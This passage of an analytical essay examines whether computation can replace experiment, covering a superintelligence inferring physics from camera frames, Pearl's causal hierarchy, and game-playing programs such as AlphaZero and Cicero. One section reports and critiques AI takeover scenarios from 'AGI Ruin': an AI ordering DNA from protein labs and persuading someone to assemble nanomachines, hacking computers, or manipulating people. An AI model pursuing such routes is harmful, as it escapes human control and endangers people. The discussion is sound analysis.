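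Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still, because their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. Astronomers distinguished them using the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, tracked through telescopes over a very long time, and photographs of starlight bending past the Sun during an eclipse. Grass doesn't help much either, because its shape depends on its mass, density and cell structure, none of which the camera shows.

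### The pull between two apples

A superintelligence might hope to see gravity directly, by watching two apples fall side by side and checking whether they drift together. Take apples of 0.1 kg each with their centres 0.5 m apart. Newton's law gives

F = G m₁m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's post gets the force about right but gives an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², more than ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out the division by 0.1 kg. The post also says the apples would take five days to collide in empty space, but they would take about 1.2 days. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, compared with the post's figure of a tenth of a nanometre.

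These corrections don't change the conclusion. If the picture is a metre wide and 1,920 pixels across, 1.3 nanometres is about 1/400,000 of a pixel. A real apple in front of a webcam also falls for much less than ten seconds. A drop of 1.2 metres takes half a second, and in that time each apple moves sideways by about 3 picometres, much less than the radius of a hydrogen atom.

Air is a bigger problem than resolution. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, about 7.5 billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. If gusts were perfectly random, an observer could average them out, but this would take more than 10¹⁹ videos because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Gusts are not perfectly random, though. Two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, which might push them slightly together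 every time. Averaging wouldn't remove that push, and a superintelligence that didn't know about wind couldn't subtract it.

In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory by removing everything else that could move them. He hung a bar with a ball at each end from a thin wire, brought much heavier balls (about 160 kg each) close to the small ones, and measured how far the wire twisted. An enclosure kept out draughts, and he could move the heavy balls to the other side and watch the bar swing the other way. titotal argues that nobody runs such an experiment by accident. Cavendish could vary one cause and hold the others constant, whereas a passive video mixes their effects together.

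titotal ends by revealing a trick. The post opens with pictures of an apple and of grass, and invites readers to consider how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Both are computer graphics, and the programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence has to allow for this possibility, and if it is looking at a simulation, the simplest assumption is that the programmers included only the physics they needed. Defenders replied that artists model their apples on real ones, so a rendered picture still carries traces of the world that produced it. That is true, but those traces concern what apples look like, and the artist could have made the apple fall at any speed.

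### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, and perhaps not dominant, whereas titotal mostly attacks the idea that the frames would make it probable. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a theory 20 bits longer than a rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, and if both fit the three frames equally well, that ratio doesn't change. Whether such a theory is "under consideration" depends on how many theories the reasoner can keep in mind, and a superintelligence could presumably keep far more than a physicist can.

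This defence works, but if general relativity is on the list because it is short, it was on the list before the camera was switched on. The video helps only by eliminating worlds without solid objects or acceleration, which raises the probability of every remaining theory. titotal makes a similar point, saying that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing it, and that what matters is whether knowledge gained from the frames could be used to achieve something. An unconfirmed list does have one use, which is to show a reasoner which experiment would best separate the candidates, but the reasoner still has to get somebody to do that experiment.

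People still disagree about how short a description general relativity needs. One defender argued that Newton's theory seems simpler only because we learn it first, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural. He added that a theory can be easy to state but hard to compute, since writing a program that solves Einstein's equations is much harder than writing the equations down. titotal conceded that general relativity could be simpler for somebody who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for somebody with only three pictures. For that person, a constant downward acceleration with no theory of gravity is a shorter explanation than either Newton's theory or general relativity.

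### How many bits lead from laws to pixels

Both sides had left out the rules that link the laws of physics to the pixels in an image. To predict a pixel, a hypothesis must also specify that there is a planet with apples on it, that a camera is pointing at one, how the lens bends light, and how the device turns light into numbers. One commenter argued that these rules would take many more bits than the laws, so an ideal agent might prefer odd laws that needed fewer linking rules. Another replied that general relativity and quantum theory might each take less than a kilobyte, that the linking rules might fit in about a megabyte, and that a few images already contain a couple of megabytes.

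Neither side had calculated any of this. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, contain about 22 million bits. Much of that is sensor noise, which no theory can predict and every theory must encode in full, so a theory can only save bits on the rest. If a program with a planet, a camera and general relativity is 500 bits longer than one that merely draws a red ball speeding up, it must save more than 500 bits by predicting the pixels better. The apple's motion can't provide those savings, because the simpler program already gets it right. They would have to come from something else in the picture, such as the way light scatters off wet skin or the colours at the edge of a shadow.

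Five hundred bits is a tiny fraction of 22 million, so a real photograph might contain such regularities. Some commenters proposed that a superintelligence could work from the behaviour of light to electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam reduces all light to three numbers per pixel, through filters whose properties the superintelligence doesn't know, and that these numbers don't give it a spectrum. Judging by the discussion, an ideal reasoner could conceivably get from light to relativity, but nobody has shown a way that works.

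Finding the link to pixels also takes computing power. One commenter estimated that if every atom in the Milky Way worked for a century, and each test took a million atom-seconds, they could try every program up to about 30 bytes long. A very compact program for drawing three-dimensional scenes takes 64 bytes. A physical machine therefore couldn't find the answer by trying every program in order of length, and would need good guesses about where to look. Defenders answered that mathematicians don't search blindly either, which is true, but people developed much of their sense of which ideas are promising by studying the physical world.

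### Is a medium-bandwidth channel enough?

titotal doesn't find the limits of a two-frame AI very reassuring, because a real one would have much more to work with. Yudkowsky's later argument is about such a system. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would easily build up overwhelming capabilities that no longer depended on human infrastructure. His illustration repeats the end of the 2008 story. The AI gets internet access, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix the results. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which makes the machines that the AI actually wants.

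Yudkowsky doesn't say how many bits per second count as medium bandwidth, but his example needs very few bits. A protein of 300 amino acids takes 900 letters of DNA, and each letter is one of four, so an order for it comes to 1,800 bits, less than a short email. The hard part is knowing which DNA to order. There are about 10³⁹⁰ possible proteins of that length, and the AI must pick several that fold correctly, fit together and go on to build something, ideally at the first attempt. The claim therefore depends much less on bandwidth than on whether the AI could already know enough chemistry.

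Yudkowsky cites progress on protein folding as evidence that it could. He writes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve the problem, but have said so less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that computation can replace many individual measurements. But it learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no comparable collection exists for self-building machines, which nobody has made.

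One line of criticism starting from this gap argues that an AI designing a new kind of molecular machine needs measurements of those particular molecules, and so needs laboratory feedback, just as physicists need particle accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies. A participant in the same discussion agreed, but hoped that many rounds of testing could be done quickly. Another critic thought that building the facilities alone might take more than a year. In the edition of the essay published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky writes that nobody could afford a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology. He concludes that an AI able to build it must carry over abilities from other problems. His scenario therefore depends on how well skills transfer to a field with almost no data, and the number of channels doesn't settle that question.

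Other critics accept that such technology is possible but question the timing. They argue that before any AI could design it, weaker AIs would have transformed research and given people time to prepare defences, including against foreseeable attacks. Some of these critics add that the weaker AIs might also do great harm by more ordinary methods, so this objection is more about how a disaster would happen than how likely it is.

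Yudkowsky's supporters reply that the tiny machines were only an example. Yudkowsky describes the scenario as a lower bound on what a powerful mind could do, and one supporter denied that an AI would need nanotechnology before taking over, since it could rely on people and their factories for as long as necessary. Yudkowsky also lists other routes, including an AI that hacks enough computers to build a smarter successor, and one that can manipulate people and has any two-way channel with them. These routes require knowledge of software and human behaviour, which the written record covers far better than unbuilt molecules. Attempts to break into a server or win somebody's trust can also produce results within seconds or days, so an AI that guessed wrong could often try again.

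## Cause and effect from records alone

An AI that tries to win somebody's trust soon finds out whether its approach worked, but an AI that has only records can't test anything. The theory of causal inference describes how this limits what it can learn, and provides the strongest formal argument that computation cannot replace intervention.

### Three levels of question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory, sorts questions about a system into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (Pearl, 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*). An association question asks what you can learn about one thing from seeing another. For example, sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. An intervention question asks what would happen if somebody made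 a change, such as doubling a price. A counterfactual question asks how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether my headache would have gone if I hadn't taken the aspirin.

The first two levels are easy to confuse. Suppose the lock-maker's archive covers an older lock, and half the weeks in it fall during waves of bicycle theft, when the shop usually raised the price.

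| Kind of week | Share of weeks at £60 | Weekly sales at £60 | Weekly sales at £50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft wave | 80% | 30 | 40 |
| Calm | 20% | 10 | 20 |

The shop sold 26 locks in an average week at £60 and 24 in an average week at £50, so the higher price went with higher sales. But in both kinds of week the higher price lost the shop ten sales. Somebody who knows about the theft waves can correct for them by giving the two kinds of week equal weight, which gives 20 sales at £60 and 30 at £50. Pearl's general rule is

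P(y | do(x)) = Σ(z) P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets x, and z is whatever influences both x and y (in this case, theft waves). The arithmetic is simple, but the result is right only if nothing else influenced both price and sales. Pearl explains that data on these three variables can neither confirm nor refute that.

### Two explanations for the same log

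Sometimes the direction of influence is unknown. Suppose an unfamiliar machine has two lights, X and Y, that are each on half the time and agree 80% of the time. X may come on at random and cause Y to match it 80% of the time, or the reverse may be true. Both explanations predict that both lights will be on 40% of the time, both off 40%, only X on 10%, and only Y on 10%. Any log of the lights is equally probable under both, so even a trillion entries would provide no evidence for one over the other. The programs that describe the two explanations are about equally long, so an ideal reasoner of Solomonoff's kind would give them roughly even odds.

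Now somebody switches X on by hand and watches Y. If X causes Y, Y will be on in 80% of trials. If Y causes X, forcing X does nothing to Y, which will be on in 50%. Each trial with Y on multiplies the odds for the first explanation by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each trial with Y off multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. In bits, that is 0.68 in favour or 1.32 against. If the first explanation is true, a trial gives on average

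0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 10 bits of evidence, or about 36 trials on average. A run of 36 trials in which Y came on only 25 times would leave odds of about 5 to 1. A faster computer would not reduce the number of trials needed.

A third explanation is that a hidden part drives both lights and each matches it about 89% of the time, which would produce the same log. Forcing X would then leave Y at 50%, just as it would if Y caused X, so the experimenter would also have to force Y and watch X to tell these two explanations apart.

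### Why more data and bigger networks do not help

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses structural causal models, in which a mechanism computes each variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved background influences. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. The paper proves the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that, for almost all such models, data from one level, such as passive observation, leave open some questions at the next, such as intervention. Exceptions exist, but they have probability zero, like a dart landing exactly on a chosen line. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains a stronger result for interventions, that passive data never determine the results of every possible one.

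Bareinboim and colleagues stress that in Pearl's hierarchy, "no amount of time or space for computation" lets a reasoner draw conclusions at a higher level from data at a lower one. They distinguish it from the many hierarchies in computer science in which a machine with more time or memory can solve harder problems.

A larger neural network does not remove this limit, even though large enough networks can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that for every structural causal model there is a neural network that matches it at all three levels. It also shows that other networks match the model equally well on passive data but predict different effects of interventions, so training on passive data cannot identify the right network.

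The number of missing bits can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) constructs a family of systems, and one with 101 lights would work as follows. A master light comes on at random, and fifty lights in a first row copy it. Each of fifty lights in a second row comes on only if the master light and certain first-row lights are on. In the log, all the lights are on half the time and all are off the other half. There are 2,500 possible connections between the rows, and the log contains no information about which ones are present. If somebody chose the connections at random, a learner with an unlimited log would identify them all with a probability of at most 2^−2,500. Fifty experiments would be enough to identify them. In each, someone would switch off a different first-row light by hand, many times, and see which second-row lights always go out with it.

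This machine is an extreme case because it shows only two states. Emadi also proves that the gap shrinks to a constant number of bits if every state sometimes occurs, the background influences are independent, and the learner already has the wiring diagram.

Experiments have a similar limit one level up. If half the people who take aspirin in a trial lose their headache, and so do half of those who don't take it, aspirin may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prolong the headache of everyone who would have recovered. No trial could show which is true, because the totals would be the same and nobody can both take the pill and not take it. Someone deciding whether to hand out aspirin needs only the totals, so the gap between the first two levels matters more for influence.

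### How many experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count the experiments needed to find every direct causal link among N variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any system of more than two variables. In the worst case all N − 1 are necessary, even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results.

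Randomising many variables at once greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment shows the direction of a link between two variables when it randomises exactly one of them. An experimenter can therefore number the variables in binary and randomise those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets tested. Including one round of passive observation, about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables. For 1,024 variables that means 11 instead of 1,023, a saving like that in the search for the infected blood sample. The method requires that the experimenter can manipulate all the variables at once, which is possible with lights but hardly with a national economy.

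These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and exact results from each experiment. In practice, each experiment would need many trials, like the 36 above.

### Assumptions that can stand in for an experiment

The theorems apply to a reasoner that assumes nothing about how the system works. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say in *Causal Inference* that the whole field needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. With such assumptions, passive data can reveal a good deal about cause and effect.

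Correlations among three variables can sometimes show the direction of cause. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same B. The same happens if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) calls such structures Markov equivalent, and passive data can't separate them without further assumptions. But if A and C both cause B, they are uncorrelated overall and become correlated among cases with the same B, which identifies B as the common effect. For example, burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, but if a burglar alarm rang on a night without an earthquake, there was probably a burglar. The inference relies on "faithfulness", the assumption that influences never cancel out exactly. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but in a small sample a near-cancellation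 looks the same as an exact one.

Assumptions about noise can reveal which of two variables causes the other. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be that number plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin flip. Given X, Y is always X or X + 1 with equal probability. In the other direction, the noise depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6, but for any value in between, X could be either of two numbers. A reasoner who assumes that noise doesn't depend on the cause will conclude that X causes Y. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, note that such assumptions about noise and mechanisms can make the full causal structure recoverable from passive data. They would not help with the two lights, where the noise is the same in both directions.

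A reasoner with a general preference for simple mechanisms would choose the same direction for the die, because the reverse rule needs special cases for 1 and 7. But if the true mechanism were the longer one, and both fitted the data equally well, the reasoner would stay wrong however much data it collected.

Records can also contain unplanned experiments. Suppose the machine's log includes a period when something outside made X come on 90% of the time. If X causes Y, then Y still matches X 80% of the time, but the chance that X is on when Y is on rises from 80% to about 97%. The first rule stayed the same while the second changed, which suggests that the first is the mechanism. Gamella and Heinze-Deml build on a method that searches for such stable rules across different conditions. The method doesn't require knowing what changed, but it assumes that the change did not act directly on the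 effect. Timestamps also help. If Y never comes on before X, Y is unlikely to be the cause, although a hidden part could still drive both with different delays.

### Experiments that other people have reported

The most important exception for an AI trained on text is that people write down the results of their experiments. A sentence such as "we switched X on by hand 36 times and Y came on 29 times" describes an intervention, whereas the theorems concern passive data about the system itself. Pearl's rule is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. Trials, repair manuals and accounts of what happened when somebody tried something contain plenty of information from the second level, intervention. The reader still has to trust that the experimenter did what the report describes.

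In 2018 Pearl wrote that no existing learning machine could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as banning cigarettes. Richens and Everitt (2024) report in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that large models have since achieved the best results on tests of causal reasoning, and that researchers disagree about whether this is real causal reasoning. Much of the success could come from text that states causes outright, and such text would be useful to an agent whether or not the reasoning is real.

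Where people already know the mechanisms, computation can replace many new experiments, because it can predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried. Bareinboim and colleagues make this exception themselves, citing Newtonian physics and molecular biology. Physicists mostly discovered the mechanisms of physics by isolating one influence at a time, as Cavendish did, but an AI that has read the results doesn't need to repeat the work.

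Such records contain no trials of a lock that went on sale this morning or of a molecule that nobody has made. If known mechanisms govern the new thing, an agent can calculate how it will behave. Otherwise it has to extrapolate from similar cases. Many experiments also stay private. A large retailer may have tested thousands of prices on its customers, but few of the results will appear in the public text a model is trained on. An agent could get them from a leaked file, but not from more computing power.

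The records are least informative about how people will react to the agent itself. Pearl argues that sales data can't be used to predict the effect of doubling a price because customers may respond to that change differently than they did to earlier ones. Similarly, an agent trying to predict whether a particular manager will believe its emails has records of how people have treated other senders. It may predict fairly well from these, because people are alike in many ways. But it has no record of that manager reading its emails, and once it has sent a few, the manager's opinion of it will have changed.

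In *Causality in the human niche*, a review of how people reason about causes, Lange and Kording (2025) agree that scale alone cannot overcome hidden common causes. But they think researchers put too much emphasis on mathematical guarantees, when a rough model is often good enough to act on. They also point out that people can usually intervene, which makes learning much easier. An AI can intervene only if it has write access or somebody to act for it.

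### What an agent that acts well must have learned

None of this would matter much to an agent that could act well without knowing causes. Two papers led by Jonathan Richens at Google DeepMind show limits on when that is possible. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed but can't retrain. They prove that if its decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of changes, an approximately correct causal model of the environment can be derived from those decisions. If the decisions are always the best possible, the model is exact.

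The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices, as a bet on the two lights illustrates. The agent sees X and may bet that Y matches it. It wins £1 if it is right and loses £2 if it is wrong, so it should bet when the chance of a match is above two thirds. Normally the chance is 80%, so it bets. Suppose the agent learns that somebody sets X by coin toss in a fraction q of the rounds. If X causes Y, the chance stays at 80% and the agent should always bet. If Y causes X, the chance falls to 80% − 30% × q, and the agent should stop betting once q passes 44%. A good bettor's choices therefore show which light it takes to be the cause, and the value of q at which it stops shows how strongly it expects the lights to match.

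Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can produce an agent that is reliable under all these changes. The data can include other people's experiments, so this doesn't prove that the agent must run its own. The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It also requires good decisions after changes to every relevant variable, and an agent could gain a good deal of influence while coping with far fewer changes.

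Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, remove that last restriction and look at agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with some probability P. If an agent can achieve goals made of up to n successive sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then its choices determine an estimate of every such probability, with an error of at most

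√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that achieves 201-step goals at 90% of the best possible rate must in effect know the probability to within about 5 percentage points. The method again has the agent choose between two incompatible goals and infers from its choice which one is more achievable. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

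The method was tested in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training data, the agent achieved longer goals and the extracted model became more accurate, even though the agent failed some goals completely at every stage.

Richens and colleagues infer that where nobody can feasibly learn a model in advance, an agent will need to learn some things on the job, and that how quickly it can interact with the world will limit this learning. Their theorem doesn't cover where an agent's knowledge comes from. In their test, the agent learned from a log of random actions, which amounts to a long series of experiments it did not have to choose. With 20 states and 5 actions, such a log can cover every action in every state, but no archive does this for a market or a government.

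The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of that state and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

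## Games: where a simulator replaces the world, and where people are needed

In a board game, unlike a market, a computer can try any move in any position, because people wrote all the game's rules. In 2017, researchers at Google's DeepMind used this to teach AlphaZero chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without showing it any human games.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v, its estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The network starts with random parameters, so its first estimates are worthless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it improves:

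1. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not tried much.
2. It picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. Call these proportions π.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give a result z of −1, 0 or 1.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The part with z and v makes the network better at predicting results, and the part with π and p moves its probabilities towards those of the search.
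5. It plays new games with the adjusted network.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it leads to checkmate and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then raises the network's probability for similar sacrifices, so the next search starts from better estimates and can search more moves ahead.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, and an earlier DeepMind Go program after eight. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. It had also rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings, so it had recovered much of what people learned over centuries of play, starting from only the rules.

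The full chess run took nine hours, but that understates the effort. About 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games, which would be roughly five years of work for one chip. They produced 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

All this practice was useful because the rules of a game simulate it exactly and determine who won, so nobody had to judge the games. A blunder wasted only a fraction of a second of computing time. Few activities outside games have all these properties.

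### Why AlphaZero did not need to know its opponent

Chess also has only two players, whose interests are exactly opposed. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this helps. A player who chooses at random among the three options, with equal chances, will break even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. Every finite game of this type has an equally safe strategy, provided neither side starts with an advantage. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play can in principle find it, given enough computing power and memory. A player using this strategy needs no information about the opponent's habits.

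In the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders at the same time. A unit rarely gets far alone but can support another unit's move, including another player's, so players need allies even though only one can win outright. Players negotiate in private before each turn in the full game, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

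*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Facebook program that learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA's network proposes a shortlist. The program then looks for an equilibrium among the shortlisted options, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. DORA also tries small changes to its best options in case one works better.

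DORA's first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Overall it scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

DORA still had weaknesses that strong players had not found. Another program, trained specifically to exploit them, won about 86% of games against it.

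### Conventions that nobody else shares

In the seven-player game, a player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. When DORA played against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, it scored 11.0%. When one SearchBot played against six DORAs, it scored 1.1%. DORA played very well when most of the other players were copies of itself, but scored below average against programs that played like people.

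For example, suppose two allies can attack either of two provinces, and the attack works only if both choose the same one. Through self-play, a program might settle on always attacking the northern province. That is an equilibrium, because neither ally gains by switching alone, but always attacking the southern one is an equally good equilibrium. If people prefer the south, the program's attacks with human allies will fail, even though its simulator was exact and its calculations were correct.

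If a game contains 20 such choices, then 2²⁰, or about a million, complete sets of habits score equally well in self-play. A faster computer can't work out which set the people at the table use, for the same reason that it can't tell from a log which of two lights causes the other. Twenty well-chosen observations of those people would show which set they use.

The philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions fits this case. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises his idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. The programs' results are further evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start, and each version scored 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. They also trained a program on human games and then improved it by self-play.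 It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but 3.2% against six DORAs.

Language is the clearest case, because a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not invent English. For this reason, the 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy says that self-play alone can't guarantee good cooperation with people "even with *infinite* compute and memory". AIXI, the ideal agent, would have the same difficulty if it learned only from games against itself.

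### Adding a record of how people play

The 2022 paper's solution was to let the program look for better moves while penalising it for straying too far from human play. The program first learns to imitate people from a collection of their games, which gives a probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a. Self-play estimates Q(a), the score the action should lead to. In simplified form, the program predicts

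π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where λ sets how closely players stick to human habits. Suppose 90% of people would defend a province and 10% would attack, and attacking would add 0.05 to the expected score. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives attacking a probability of about 15%. With λ at 0.01 it gives 94%.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some that play very much like humans and some that are more calculating. For its own moves after the opening turn, it uses a very low λ so it can exploit the moves it expects people to make.

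Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs against people in 200 no-press games. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stays close to human play during training | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with more freedom | 26% |
| BRBot | Learns to beat an imitation of people | 23% |
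| DORA | None | 13% |

Each program played 50 games, and each average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the results don't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, scored close to the 14.3% of an average player in this tournament. Adding human games roughly doubled the score. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

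### Cicero and negotiation in words

Meta then built Cicero for the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes three components. A planner based on the same formula uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, then chooses an action for Cicero and a matching action to seek from the other player. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns that plan into a message. Filters then reject messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

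Cicero needed a great deal of human data. Its language model first learned from internet text, then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. The full dataset had 125,261 games, some without messages. Training by simulating conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computing, so the researchers used records of human moves to capture how conversation affected play.

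In autumn 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know they were playing against an AI. It sent 5,277 messages, scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and the researchers suspect that this helped to hide Cicero's occasional contradictions. They also note that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn and did not plan how to build relationships over a whole game.

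Cicero's planner may explain more of its success than its messages do. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. Diplodocus achieved a similar average score without sending any messages, though against different players.

### Later work on playing with people

The programs trained on human data did more than imitate people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players describe moves by Diplodocus that most people would avoid. It sometimes gave up areas that people consider vital so it could push into others that were easier to defend. In one game it moved early into an Austrian home centre, which players would often take as an act of war. One expert said it "really pushed the skill ceiling". Self-play found strategies that were missing from the human data, and training on that data kept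 Diplodocus compatible enough with people to use them.

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had models play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small model. Larger models scored higher on average, although error rates ranged from 6% to 14%. Unlike DORA, the models already knew English and a good deal about how people bargain. But their opponents were copies of one model, so the results don't show how well the models would do against people.

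Some researchers hope to avoid human data by training an agent with many different partners. An agent that has met many conventions might recognise a new partner's habits after a few moves. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains an agent to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a population of self-play partners that have developed different habits. It reports better results than earlier methods when the agent plays with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) mentions a related result in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Agents trained with Other-Play, which is designed to stop them depending on private conventions, scored higher with human partners than agents trained with ordinary self-play.

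These results weaken the claim that an agent needs a record of human behaviour before it can cooperate with people. The agent may only need to have seen a wide range of possible behaviour and then to watch its particular partner, though this still requires contact with that partner. But Overcooked is a simple game, with far fewer possible conventions than Diplomacy or ordinary speech. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown such methods to be competitive with people in large cooperative games.

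### The speed-limit argument

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuasion, compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars to show what is missing outside games. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology lets them drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data from that driving improves the technology. But this took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before.

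Suppose a developer begins with 1,000 km of driving, needs a billion, and can safely double the distance in each round. If driving, analysis and official approval take a year per round, the 20 rounds needed will take 20 years. If each round took ten minutes, as it might in a simulator, all 20 would take three hours and 20 minutes. A faster computer would speed up the analysis but not the driving or the approval.

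Narayanan and Kapoor expect milder versions of the problem for AI agents that book travel or deal with customers, because errors there are still expensive. They also expect companies to have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, partly because organisations are reluctant to share private data.

Learning from old records instead can go badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This input predicted sepsis very well in the records, but on a ward, doctors prescribe antibiotics for sepsis only after somebody has noticed the illness.

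It is not quite fair to compare AlphaZero's few hours of training with the two decades of work on self-driving cars, because the hours cover only the final training run of a mature method, while the decades include inventing the methods. Researchers had worked on computer chess for more than half a century before AlphaZero. The cameras and software of the early 2000s could not have learned to drive well from any amount of road data. So safety explains only part of the difference, and better simulators might remove some of the rest.

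### Robots and cars trained in simulation

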